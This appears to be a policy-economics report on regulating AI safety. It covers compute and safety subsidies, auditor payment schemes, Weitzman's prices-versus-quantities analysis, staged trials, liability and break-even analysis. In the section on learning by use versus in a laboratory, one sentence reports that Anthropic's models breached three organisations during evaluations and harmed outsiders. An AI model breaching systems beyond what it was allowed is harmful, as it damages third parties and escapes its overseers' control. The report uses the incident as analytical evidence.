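In the model, cheaper computing can make AI more dangerous. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its safety level is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2, the multiplier is about 0.71, which would raise a developer's chance of causing a disaster from 10% to almost 14%. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of computing improves safety if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, a general subsidy for computing would make a disaster more likely.

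If the government subsidises only one developer, a large enough subsidy can make the risk of disaster as small as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to a developer that takes disasters more seriously, because its rival may cut safety to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the outcomes for many combinations of parameter values. They describe their findings as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. The model also assumes the prize is fixed. If developers valued better performance even without rivals, the favoured developer might not slow down to be careful.

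These results concern cheaper computing for any purpose, whereas a safety credit is meant to lower only the cost of safety. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three more targeted policies in a similar race:

- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, if an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a required level of safety
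- a penalty for developers whose plans fall short of that level

A subsidy for safety research, a certified subsidy and a penalty all improve safety more than a subsidy for computing that developers can use as they like. But the certified subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more effective than the research subsidy, both in cost and in the safety they achieve. One likely reason is that a developer that would have spent $10 million on safety anyway can use a $2.5 million research credit to train a larger model, whereas a certified developer has to reach the required level of safety after receiving the subsidy.

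The American proposal is closer to the research subsidy, because a developer must publish a scaling policy to claim the credit but does not have to reach any particular level of safety. Tying the credit to certification would address this if auditors could measure safety well, but they cannot yet do so for catastrophic risks. The follow-up also finds that developers might welcome a penalty, because each could then be more careful without losing the race to a reckless rival.

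In a newer model of the risk of human extinction by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more companies join the race (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). When there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can improve safety. Dziuda therefore suggests combining financial support with limits on the number of competitors. A tax credit open to every developer would provide financial support without limiting the number of competitors.

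### Fines, minimum levels and subsidies for ordinary accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies less serious errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. In its economic model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and both the developer and the businesses can make it safer by training it on more data. Accidents cost the businesses money through penalties or lost reputation. The developer does not pay for accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

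For each unit a business sells, the cost of accidents that more training could prevent is b ÷ N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the cost at a baseline level of training, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. As long as a business does some of its own training, the amount of data that maximises its profit is

N = (β × b × K ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the cost of each unit of data and K measures how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs.

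A subsidy lowers λ, while a fine for accidents raises b. If β is 1, a subsidy covering 25% of the businesses' data costs would increase N by about 15%. A fine that made accidents a third more expensive would have the same effect. The subsidy raises profits, while the fine lowers them, which could slow the adoption of AI.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. As long as the businesses that build on a developer's model do some safety training of their own, they cut it back by as much as the developer adds, so the total stays the same. A small subsidy to the developer could therefore leave the final products no safer, even if the developer spent every dollar on additional safety training. Safety would improve only if the developer did so much that the businesses stopped doing their own.

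A minimum safety level avoids that problem because it has no effect on businesses that already exceed it and makes the others do more. But if the level is too strict, businesses may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes a minimum level look more effective than it would be under a real regulator.

In Tsoy's model, competition can encourage companies to invest in safety because fewer accidents mean lower costs than their rivals have. A catastrophe would hurt careful and careless companies alike, which removes much of that advantage. The model is therefore useful for thinking about subsidies to prevent bad chatbot advice, but not for determining whether the same subsidies would prevent a catastrophe.

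### Paying the inspectors

Public money could also go to the people who check developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which AI companies must hire government-licensed private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to spend 1 unit on good inspection. In the main example, a good regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a poor one has no chance. Some companies are careful only when they see that their regulator is good.

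Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Their "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The results below assume a payment of 1.2 units and companies that are careful only under a good regulator.

| Regulator's gain or loss | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
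|---|---|---|
| Invests in good inspection | −1 | +0.2 |
| Does not invest | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator that makes companies behave well has nobody left to catch, so it loses the money it invested. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies become careless again. Under the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment because the companies are safe.

The payment has to exceed the cost of good inspection divided by (1 − p²), where p is the chance that a regulator that inspects poorly still catches an unsafe company. If good inspection costs 1 unit, the payment must exceed 1 unit when p is zero and about 1.33 units when p is 50%, because a regulator that inspects poorly will then keep its money by luck more often. Much larger payments can lead regulators to slow companies down even when the risk is low.

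Results were more mixed in simulations where regulators and companies copy their more successful peers. Many regulators invested in good inspection under the vigilant incentive, but some did not, and some companies remained unsafe. The government also needs its own way to find what a regulator missed. It might find common failures, but a weakness that could cause a catastrophe might stay hidden for years after the government has paid the regulator.

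## How does uncertainty about benefits change the choice?

Nobody knows how much harm most AI safety practices prevent. This uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer either a charge or a mandate. It matters more for timing, because a legislature that expects to learn whether a practice works can require it of some developers first and decide about the rest later.

### Setting a price or a quantity

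The usual starting point is Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which is about regulation in general. It compares a regulator that orders a company to produce a fixed amount of something useful, such as clean air, with one that sets a price and lets the company choose the amount. If the regulator knows every cost and benefit, both approaches give the same result. The choice matters when the regulator must commit before it knows the company's costs.

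Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator wants a developer to test a new model before release. The regulator expects ten weeks of testing to be best, because at that point another week would cost the developer $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. Each added week raises the cost of the next by $2 million and lowers its benefit by $1 million. But testing is equally likely to cost $2 million a week more than the regulator expects or $2 million less, and only the developer will find out which.

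A regulator could order a developer to do ten weeks of testing, or pay it $10 million for each week. With the payment, the developer tests for nine weeks if its costs are high and eleven if they are low. When costs are high, skipping the tenth week saves $11 million and allows $10.5 million of harm. When costs are low, the eleventh week costs $9 million and prevents $9.5 million of harm. The payment does better than the order by $0.5 million in both cases.

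Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²).

- Δ is the expected advantage of the price. If it is negative, the fixed quantity is better.
- σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of one more week. Here it is 2², or 4.
- C″ is the change in that cost with each extra week, which is 2.
- B″ is the change in the benefit of one more week, which is −1.

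The formula gives 4 × (−1 + 2) ÷ 8, or $0.5 million.

To derive it, suppose a week costs e more than the regulator expected. The developer cuts its testing by e ÷ C″ weeks, which brings the cost of the last week back down to the price. If every week were worth exactly the price, this adjustment would save society e² ÷ (2C″). But the weeks the developer drops are worth more than the price, and the weeks it adds when costs are low are worth less. This changes the result by B″e² ÷ (2C″²), which is a loss because B″ is negative. The average of e² is σ², so

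Δ = σ² ÷ (2C″) + σ²B″ ÷ (2C″²).

In the example, the saving is $1 million and the loss is $0.5 million. If the benefit of another week fell by $4 million with each week added, the loss would be $2 million and the fixed quantity would be better by $1 million. A fixed quantity is better whenever the benefit of another week changes faster than its cost. Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them may be inefficient, but offering a price could bring in too few planes and cause a disaster.

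The formula contains no term for uncertainty about benefits. Suppose a week of testing might prevent $1 million more or $1 million less harm than the regulator expects, for reasons unrelated to the developer's costs. Under the price, the developer is just as likely to cut its testing when testing is very useful as when it is not, so the errors cancel out on average. Ten weeks may be the wrong target, but both instruments are set to achieve it, so the average loss from that mistake is the same under both. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) reports the same result for pollution taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights when only the damage is uncertain.

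### When benefits and costs move together

The errors don't cancel if testing tends to be most useful when it is most expensive. This could easily happen in AI, because a more capable model may take more work to test and be able to do more damage. A developer facing a price would then cut its testing of the most dangerous models.

Weitzman gave the correction in a footnote. It subtracts one term from the original formula:

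Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²) − cov ÷ C″,

where cov is the covariance of the two errors, which measures how far the cost and the benefit of another week move together. If testing always prevents $1 million more harm per week when it costs $2 million more, and $1 million less when it costs $2 million less, the covariance is 2. The correction is then $1 million, and the $0.5 million advantage of the price becomes a $0.5 million disadvantage.

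Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, challenged what he described as two decades of economists treating uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice of policy instrument.

The correction can also favour a price. Better testing tools might make each week of testing cheaper and more effective, so that costs are low when benefits are high. If the errors were the same size but in opposite directions, the price's advantage would rise to $1.5 million. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common among AI safety practices.

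### Where the formula fits AI poorly

Weitzman's quantity order sets an amount, which the company can provide in the cheapest way it knows, whereas many mandates prescribe a method. Developer B, for example, could match the protection of the $30 million practice for $13 million by isolating its computers. If benefits fell steeply once protection dropped below a certain level, that would be a reason to order B to reach that level, but not to order it to use the $30 million practice.

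The formula also assumes that benefits change smoothly around the target, but the harm from AI may jump at a threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability shows up only in the tenth week of testing, and releasing the model without finding it would cause $50 million of expected harm. Under the price, the developer would stop after nine weeks half the time. The expected loss would be $25 million, compared with the price's $0.5 million advantage.

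Weitzman therefore preferred fixed quantities near such thresholds, like the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. But the regulator has to know where the threshold is. If the ability showed up only in the eleventh week, an order for ten weeks would always miss it, while the price would lead the developer to find it half the time.

The number of developers also affects the choice. If only the combined amount of protection matters and developers' costs are independent, high costs at one developer tend to offset low costs at another, so the total varies less under a price. Developers with low costs also provide more of the protection. With n developers that together have the same costs as the single one, the loss term in the formula is divided by n. Five developers would reduce the $2 million loss in the steep case to $0.4 million, making the price the better choice by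 $0.6 million. This effect may be weak in AI, because the leading developers use similar technology and their costs probably rise and fall together. The combined amount of protection is also not all that matters, since one developer's extra testing does not make another's model safe.

A price usually works better than a fixed limit when harm builds up over many years. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) estimated that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefits of a fixed limit. The damage from these gases depends on the accumulated total, which one year's emissions hardly change, so the benefit of cutting another ton is almost constant within a year. A price has less of an advantage for pollutants that disappear slowly or when people give more weight to the future, according to a summary of later work by Karp and Hoel (2001).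 Some AI harms may accumulate, such as those from false information that stays online, but the harm from a single release that helped someone build a biological weapon would not.

### Whether to act, how strictly and with which instrument

Uncertainty about benefits has different effects on whether to act and on which instrument to choose. In the earlier examples, the safety practice prevented $12 million of harm a year at each developer. Suppose this figure is an average, with a 10% chance that the practice works and prevents $120 million of expected harm a year at each, and a 90% chance that it prevents nothing.

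A government that has to decide once and cares only about average results should ignore the difference. At developer A, the practice costs $10 million a year and brings $4 million of private benefit. Counting the expected benefit to others, its expected net gain is still $6 million. The most likely result is a loss of $6 million, so a legislature that planned only for that case would reject a worthwhile practice.

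Uncertainty can also justify stricter rules. Pizer (1996), in *Optimal Choice of Policy Instrument and Stringency Under Uncertainty*, found that the best climate policy cuts emissions further when it allows for a range of possible values than when it relies on a single central estimate. This can happen when damage rises faster than its cause. If the damage from a data leak is the square of its size, a leak of size 2 does 4 units of damage. A leak that is equally likely to be of size 1 or size 3 has the same average size, but it does either 1 or 9 units of damage, an average of 5.

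The choice of instrument is linked to how strict the policy should be. Newell and Pizer found that when the benefit of cutting another unit of emissions hardly changes with how much has already been cut, the best policy tends to be mild and based on a price. When that benefit changes steeply, a fixed limit may be better, but drastic cuts are then usually worthwhile too. They used this to criticise the Kyoto Protocol, whose fixed limits on greenhouse gases would have reduced global emissions by only about 5%. In their view, damage serious enough to justify fixed limits would have justified much larger cuts. The argument applies to harm that accumulates, so it is less useful for sudden AI accidents.

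The instruments also require different people to judge the benefits at different times. An official setting a charge must estimate the harm beforehand. If the official thinks the practice has a 10% chance of working, the right charge for skipping it is $12 million. A would then adopt the practice and B would pay the charge, as they would at any estimate between 5% and about 22%. At 4%, the charge would be $4.8 million and A would skip the practice too.

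Liability doesn't require an official estimate of a practice's benefits, but victims have to prove afterwards that the developer caused the harm. Under a negligence rule, they also have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have used a practice with only a 10% chance of working. If developer A thinks the chance is only 4%, it will skip the practice even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

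To pass a mandate, a legislature must believe the practice is likely enough to work. It doesn't have to put a figure on the harm, but if the mandate covers every developer, it has to judge correctly whether the practice is worth requiring at each one. The practice is worth requiring at developer A if its chance of working is above 5%, but at developer B only if the chance is above about 22%.

### Learning from developer A

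Requiring B to adopt the practice immediately would still lose an expected $14 million a year. But suppose that a year of use at A reveals whether the practice works, and that the result is the same for both developers. The legislature can then require it of B only if it works, which has a 10% chance. If it does, society gains $94 million a year ($124 million of benefits minus the $30 million cost). The expected gain is 10% of that, $9.4 million a year.

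A also benefits from finding out whether the practice works. If it turns out to be useless, A can stop after the first year and avoid a net cost of $6 million a year.

| Expected net gain per year, from the second year | Developer A | Developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must use the practice, whatever A's experience | +$6M | −$14M | −$8M |
| Only A must use it, whatever its experience | +$6M | $0 | +$6M |
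| A goes first, and both use the practice afterwards only if it works | +$11.4M | +$9.4M | +$20.8M |

The information is therefore worth $14.8 million a year compared with the best policy that ignores it.

This is optimistic, because a year of use would rarely settle whether the practice works. If the trial's result is correct 90% of the time, a favourable result raises the chance that the practice works from 10% to 50%, and the expected gain from B falls to about $6.1 million a year. If the result is correct 80% of the time, the gain is about $2.8 million. Below about 71%, the trial would not help with the decision about B, because even a favourable result would not justify spending $30 million. Because catastrophes are rare, a trial would have to measure something more frequent, such as the number of attacks the practice stops.

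A $12 million charge would also start the trial, since only A would adopt the practice. Officials could then raise the charge to $120 million if the practice worked or abolish it if it didn't. Liability could also lead A to adopt the practice, but A would have little reason to share what it learned with a rival.

### Trials, expiry dates and staged duties

A trial by developer A gives other developers and the public information that A has no reason to pay for. The government therefore has a reason to make A go first or to subsidise its trial, even if it wouldn't subsidise the practice permanently.

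The government should not let A judge the result, however. A would save $6 million a year if everyone concluded that the practice was useless, but it might also want the practice judged useful so that its rival would face a $30 million bill. An independent evaluator would have neither interest, and the law could define success before the trial.

An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider a mandate, but it doesn't produce evidence. If nobody had studied the practice by the time A's mandate expired, the best estimate would still be a gain of $6 million a year, and letting the mandate lapse would give up that expected gain. B's mandate has an expected loss of $14 million a year, so it should lapse unless there is good evidence that the practice works. Whether a mandate continues or lapses by default should therefore depend on its expected net gain without new evidence.

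An expiry date also saves little if developers pay most of the cost at the start. Suppose B must spend $100 million upfront to rebuild its software. If the mandate lapses after a year because the practice turned out to be useless, B can't get that money back. When most of the cost comes this early, a trial before the mandate is much more valuable than an expiry date.

Legislatures can also phase in a duty, applying it first to developers that can comply cheaply or pose the greatest danger. Illinois delays its audit duty until a year after the rest of its act takes effect. This gives auditors and developers time to prepare, but the state will learn little about what audits achieve unless some developers have audits done early. Legislators would learn more from phasing in a duty if the first group reported its costs and results before the next group had to comply.

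### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting can be risky when the harm is irreversible. For example, a developer can't get stolen model weights back once the thief has shared copies.

In the example, requiring B to adopt the practice during the trial year would lose $14 million in expectation. But suppose that, if the practice works, a year without it would also cause damage that later adoption could not undo. Since the practice has a 10% chance of working, requiring it immediately is better if that damage would exceed $140 million. If the damage would be $1 billion, the legislature should require both developers to adopt the practice immediately and remove the requirement later if the practice proves useless.

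The government has reason to wait if B can't recover the money it spends, and reason to act now if the damage can't be undone. Pindyck (1998) warns in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when outcomes are uncertain, some effects are irreversible and the government could adopt the policy later. A study that compared only the average costs and benefits of a mandate at B would leave out the option of trying the practice at A first.

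### Slowing the spread of AI

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the use of AI as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more powerful. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the new technology is safe, no matter how many industries use it.

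In these conditions, industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the technology initially has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, after an average of 20 years. If it does, half the industries using the technology can't abandon it, and each of these suffers yearly damage of one to five times what it could produce with the technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a later one has fallen to about 8%. They calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

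In this example, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the harm from an irreversible disaster would keep growing, while a short delay would sacrifice little compared with the long-run benefits. But if a disaster would do less harm than the technology does good, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Companies adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each industry would correct this. The yearly tax is

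μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q ÷ (ρ − g).

Here μ is the chance that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The damage to others is (δ − γ) × Q, where Q is the quality of the technology, δ is the total damage per unit of quality and γ is the part that companies bear. ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's rate of improvement.

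The example assumes a discount rate of 4% and damage to others equal to the industry's whole output. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the tax is about 36% of output. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the tax is 250% of output, which would work like a ban. The tax falls towards zero over time only if λ is greater than g, so that people's growing confidence outweighs the growing damage.

A single tax for all industries often works less well. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax can delay adoption, but it can't make such an industry wait longer than a less dangerous one that expects to lose more itself. Regulators could instead ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others use it. Such a ban can be better than no regulation,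 and combining it with a uniform tax is better still.

The paper says little about making companies pay after a disaster. Such payments would have the same effect as the tax if companies believed the government would collect them, but companies may doubt that it would. The model also leaves out deliberate testing, and the paper stresses that the model's parameters are highly uncertain.

### Learning from use or in a laboratory

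The case for waiting depends on how people learn about harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms become visible only when many people use a technology, so slowing its spread also slows learning.

His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 5 if AI turns out to be harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals the truth, society can stop using AI if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If p is the chance of harm, the expected gain is

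1 − 5p + 0.9 × (1 − p),

which is positive if p is below about 32%. It is then worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. A sign error in the draft's simplified formula gives a higher limit.

The table shows how learning changes the best amount of adoption in the first period. An optimist is someone who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

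| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More adoption | Less for an optimist; the same or more for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, however little they use AI, which is equivalent to assuming that they learn in a laboratory. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument, because Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations, not in ordinary use by customers. But those breaches harmed outsiders, so the learning was not confined to a laboratory.

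Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they do for many physical products. The tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but have broader effects once everyone uses it. He also finds that preparing for harm, for instance by improving cybersecurity, reduces the value of learning through early use, because there is less damage left to avoid.

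A legislature could therefore reasonably want AI tutors to be used early and widely, while delaying the release of models that might help build weapons. The tutors' effects on students are hard to predict from a test and are probably limited.

### Taxes, liability and testing before release

Taxing only proven harm can have an unwanted effect. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a choice between two competing technologies, either of which might be harmful. A tax on the expected harm of each can achieve the best result, but Gans considers it politically difficult to tax a technology before anyone has shown that it is harmful.

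Suppose one AI design earns a developer $20 million and is known to cause $10 million of harm to others. A newer design earns $13 million and has a 50% chance of causing the same harm. The older design is better for society, with a net value of $10 million compared with an expected $8 million for the newer one. But a tax only on proven harm would leave the developer $10 million from the older design and $13 million from the newer one, so it would switch to the newer one. If the developer expected to pay for any harm that occurred, it would count $5 million of expected damages against the newer design and keep the older one.

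For this reason, Gans concludes that liability does better than advance restrictions in many cases. He also finds that a tax on proven harm does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and that a ban on research is always worse than a ban on adoption. Further research may be worthwhile even on a technology known to be harmful, because it could improve the technology enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm.

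Liability looks less attractive if developers underestimate the danger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), a developer can release a model to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. The developer is more optimistic than society about the harm to others. Making it pay for the actual damage works well if everyone has the same expectations, but an optimistic developer expects to pay less and releases too much. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, as in Shavell's model.

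A tax on expected harm could correct for a developer's optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But the developer would pay less tax if it seemed pessimistic, so it has a reason to hide its real beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct regulation. When society is worried enough about a model, the regulator would limit the number of test users, then use the results to decide whether to approve the model or withdraw it.

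The limit matters because testing on users exposes people to harm. The chance that a test produces useful information is (m ÷ k)^α, where m is the number of test users, k is the number needed for certainty, and α is a number below 1 that is smaller when small tests are more informative. If k is one million and α is 0.5, a test with 250,000 users has a 50% chance of producing the information. The best number of users is

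m = k × (α × Λ × N ÷ k)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of k. N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected value of the information per person divided by the expected cost of letting one more person use the model during the test. With a population of 100 million and a Λ of 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users. A developer that ignored some of the harm and put Λ at 0.016 would choose 640,000.

Some regulators already use similar schemes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since done the same. Governments have also allowed trials of self-driving cars in restricted areas.

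The result favours regulation partly because Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's expectations. If the developer is optimistic because it understands its own AI system better, the regulator may hold back a safe system. They also acknowledge that large companies may influence the regulator and that harm to others is hard to measure.

Their policy works only if the test can be reversed, since they assume that a withdrawn model does no further harm. That assumption is plausible for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded, so any required testing would have to finish before publication.

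## How should benefits without a price be counted?

A benefit has no price when it isn't traded in a market and analysts have no accepted way to value it in money. Governments still have to weigh such benefits against priced costs, and leaving the benefits out of the total treats them as worth nothing. The usual alternative is to calculate how much the benefits would have to be worth to justify a practice, then judge whether they are plausibly worth that much.

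### Uncertain and unpriced benefits

A benefit can be certain even if it has no price. Suppose a safeguard stops a developer's staff from reading customers' private conversations. Anyone can check that it works, but nobody knows what that privacy is worth in dollars. A backup power supply, by contrast, has an uncertain benefit that can be priced. A business may never need it, but if it prevents an outage, the business can calculate how much money it saved.

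More evidence can reduce uncertainty, and expected values can account for what remains. Neither helps much with valuing privacy. A trial might show that the safeguard stopped 10,000 intrusions, but not how much each one mattered.

Safety knowledge is hard to price because rivals can use it for free. When Anthropic published the design of its classifiers, other developers could copy it without paying, so there was no sale price from which to judge what it was worth to them. An analyst could estimate the research costs they saved, but would find it much harder to value the harm prevented by safeguards they would otherwise never have built.

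Other practices prevent harm that is spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If fake recordings lead people to distrust genuine ones, a whole country is worse off, but no single person could prove a loss in court. Some diffuse harms can still be priced. If a faulty chatbot costs three million people $2 each, the total is $6 million, though hardly anyone would sue over $2 unless lawyers combined the claims. An analyst should count that $6 million as a priced harm even if no one is held liable for it.

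A small change in the chance of a catastrophe is usually uncertain and partly unpriced. Government agencies have standard values for preventing deaths, but not for preventing the collapse of a government or the loss of all future generations.

### Comparing costs alone

Suppose Developer A's safety practice costs $10 million a year, brings A $4 million of private benefit and prevents $12 million of harm to others. Analysts can price only $5 million of that harm, such as the cost of repairing computers after cyberattacks. The other $7 million is what people would pay to prevent the remaining harm if they could work out the amount. In reality, nobody would know that figure.

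If the government charges A $5 million for skipping the practice, A will pay, because adopting the practice would cost it a net $6 million. Liability capped at $5 million has the same result. A mandate with a large enough penalty makes A adopt the practice.

| Policy | Does A adopt the practice? | Resource cost | Net gain, priced benefits only | Net gain, all benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge or liability limited to $5M | No | $0 | $0 | $0 |
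| Mandate | Yes | $10M | −$1M | +$6M |
| $7M charge | Yes | $10M | −$1M | +$6M |

The $5 million charge looks best on costs alone because it achieves nothing. Adding the priced benefits narrows the gap but does not change the ranking. With all the benefits included, the mandate is better by $6 million.

The problem is the limit on the charge. A $7 million charge works as well as the mandate, and a rough estimate of the harm is enough to set it. Liability is harder to correct in this way. Courts award money for some losses without a market price, such as pain and suffering, but only when a victim has suffered such a loss.

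Comparing costs alone is fair when every policy achieves the same result, as when the Congressional Budget Office compared ways to cut petrol consumption by 10%. Such a comparison is misleading when one policy prevents more harm than another.

In February 2026 the US EPA repealed its 2024 changes to the limits on toxic pollution from coal- and oil-fired power plants. The changes included a new standard for particle pollution and stricter rules for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) estimated the savings to power companies but not the harm to health. It listed heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the known effects of breathing in particles, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution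 Standards*, but did not estimate how many cases the repeal would cause.

ABC News (2026) reported that the EPA had put dollar values on these health benefits for years but stopped because it considered the estimates too uncertain. In a separate rule on gas turbines, the agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes this and defends the older methods, which other scientists had reviewed.

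The EPA's complaint would be a good reason to publish a range. If a benefit is worth between $2 million and $20 million, leaving it out of the total counts it as zero, which the evidence rules out.

The EPA also argues that benefits from reducing pollutants a law does not target should not drive the analysis. National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) describes two lawsuits, since combined, in which states and campaign groups are challenging the repeal. A court may ask why the agency counted the savings in full but gave almost no comparable weight to health. The same dispute could arise over AI, since a duty to protect model weights from foreign spies might also stop ordinary criminals, and people benefit from that protection even if the legislature did not intend it.

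### Break-even analysis

Even economists admit that they can't yet put numbers on some important benefits, as Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) notes in an explanation of break-even analysis. This method gives the smallest value of the unpriced benefits that would justify a policy:

minimum unpriced benefit = resource cost − private benefit − priced external benefit.

For developer A, that is $10 million − $4 million − $5 million, or $1 million a year. One only has to judge whether the unpriced benefits are worth at least that much, without estimating their exact value.

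*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends the method when officials must decide but cannot quantify the benefits or the costs. In later work on financial regulation, Sunstein acknowledges that it falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis, because analysts use it only when important information is missing.

A threshold does little to help someone who has no idea whether the benefit exceeds it. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, examines this need for upper or lower bounds on the benefit. Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with others that regulators already value, such as preventing a death.

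American agencies value a prevented death at about $10 million. The figure comes from what people will pay, or give up, for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life, and most people would pay far more to avoid certain death.

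At $10 million per death, A's $1 million threshold equals preventing one death every ten years. A practice would just meet it by lowering the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people by one in 10,000. A legislator can judge whether that is plausible more easily than what "catastrophic risk reduction" is worth.

The threshold is much higher for developer B, which would have to spend $30 million to adopt the same practice, or $13 million to get the same protection by isolating its computers.

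| Option | Minimum value of the unpriced benefits per year | Equivalent in deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the practice under a mandate | $1M | 0.1 |
| A adopts it for a $6M subsidy, with a tax loss of 30 cents per dollar | $2.8M | 0.28 |
| B isolates its computers | $4M | 0.4 |
| B adopts A's practice | $21M | 2.1 |

If the unpriced benefits are worth $7 million at each developer, every option except the last is worthwhile. The last is worthwhile only if the practice lowers B's yearly chance of the 1,000-death accident by at least 0.21 percentage points. B's yearly risk without the practice would have to be at least 0.21%, or about one such accident every 480 years from B alone.

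### Cost per unit of risk removed

Analysts can also avoid pricing a benefit by dividing a practice's cost by the amount of risk it removes. Suppose that, after subtracting priced benefits, one practice costs $1 million a year and prevents 0.1 deaths a year on average, while another costs $3 million and prevents one death. The first costs $10 million per death prevented and the second $3 million, so a government with a limited budget should start with the second. The earlier estimate that automatic train braking would cost about $66 million per life saved uses this method.

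A cost-effectiveness ratio, such as dollars per death prevented, can rank practices without putting a price on the benefit, but it can't show whether even the best one is worth its cost. It also can't rank practices that prevent different kinds of harm. Comparing $3 million per death prevented with $50 per privacy breach prevented requires deciding how many breaches are as bad as a death.

### The guidance in force in the United States

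The main federal guidance is OMB's Circular A-4, which covers regulations. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but an executive order (White House, 2025) required OMB's director to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so on 12 February 2025, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy*, and the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no further change by July 2026. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, considers the 2003 version still useful but in need of improvement.

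Under the 2003 circular, agencies should carry out a break-even, or threshold, analysis when unquantified benefits or costs are likely to be important. They should also explain which of those effects matter most and why. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) quotes the circular's warning that cost-benefit analysis "can even be misleading" when important effects have no money value. An agency that published only the $1 million loss from A's practice would therefore not be following the guidance. But the circular applies only to federal agencies, so Congress and the states can pass AI laws without any such analysis.

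### Jones's estimate of justified spending

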